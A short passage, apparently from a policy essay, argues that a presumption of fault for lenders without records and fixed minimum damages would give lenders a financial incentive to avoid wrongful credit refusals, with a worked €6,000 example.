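Liability becomes much more useful if courts presume that a lender without records was at fault. Fixed minimum damages would also make small claims worth bringing. If damages were €6,000 a claim and one wrongly refused applicant in twenty claimed and won, the lender would have its extra €300 of incentive for each wrongful refusal.
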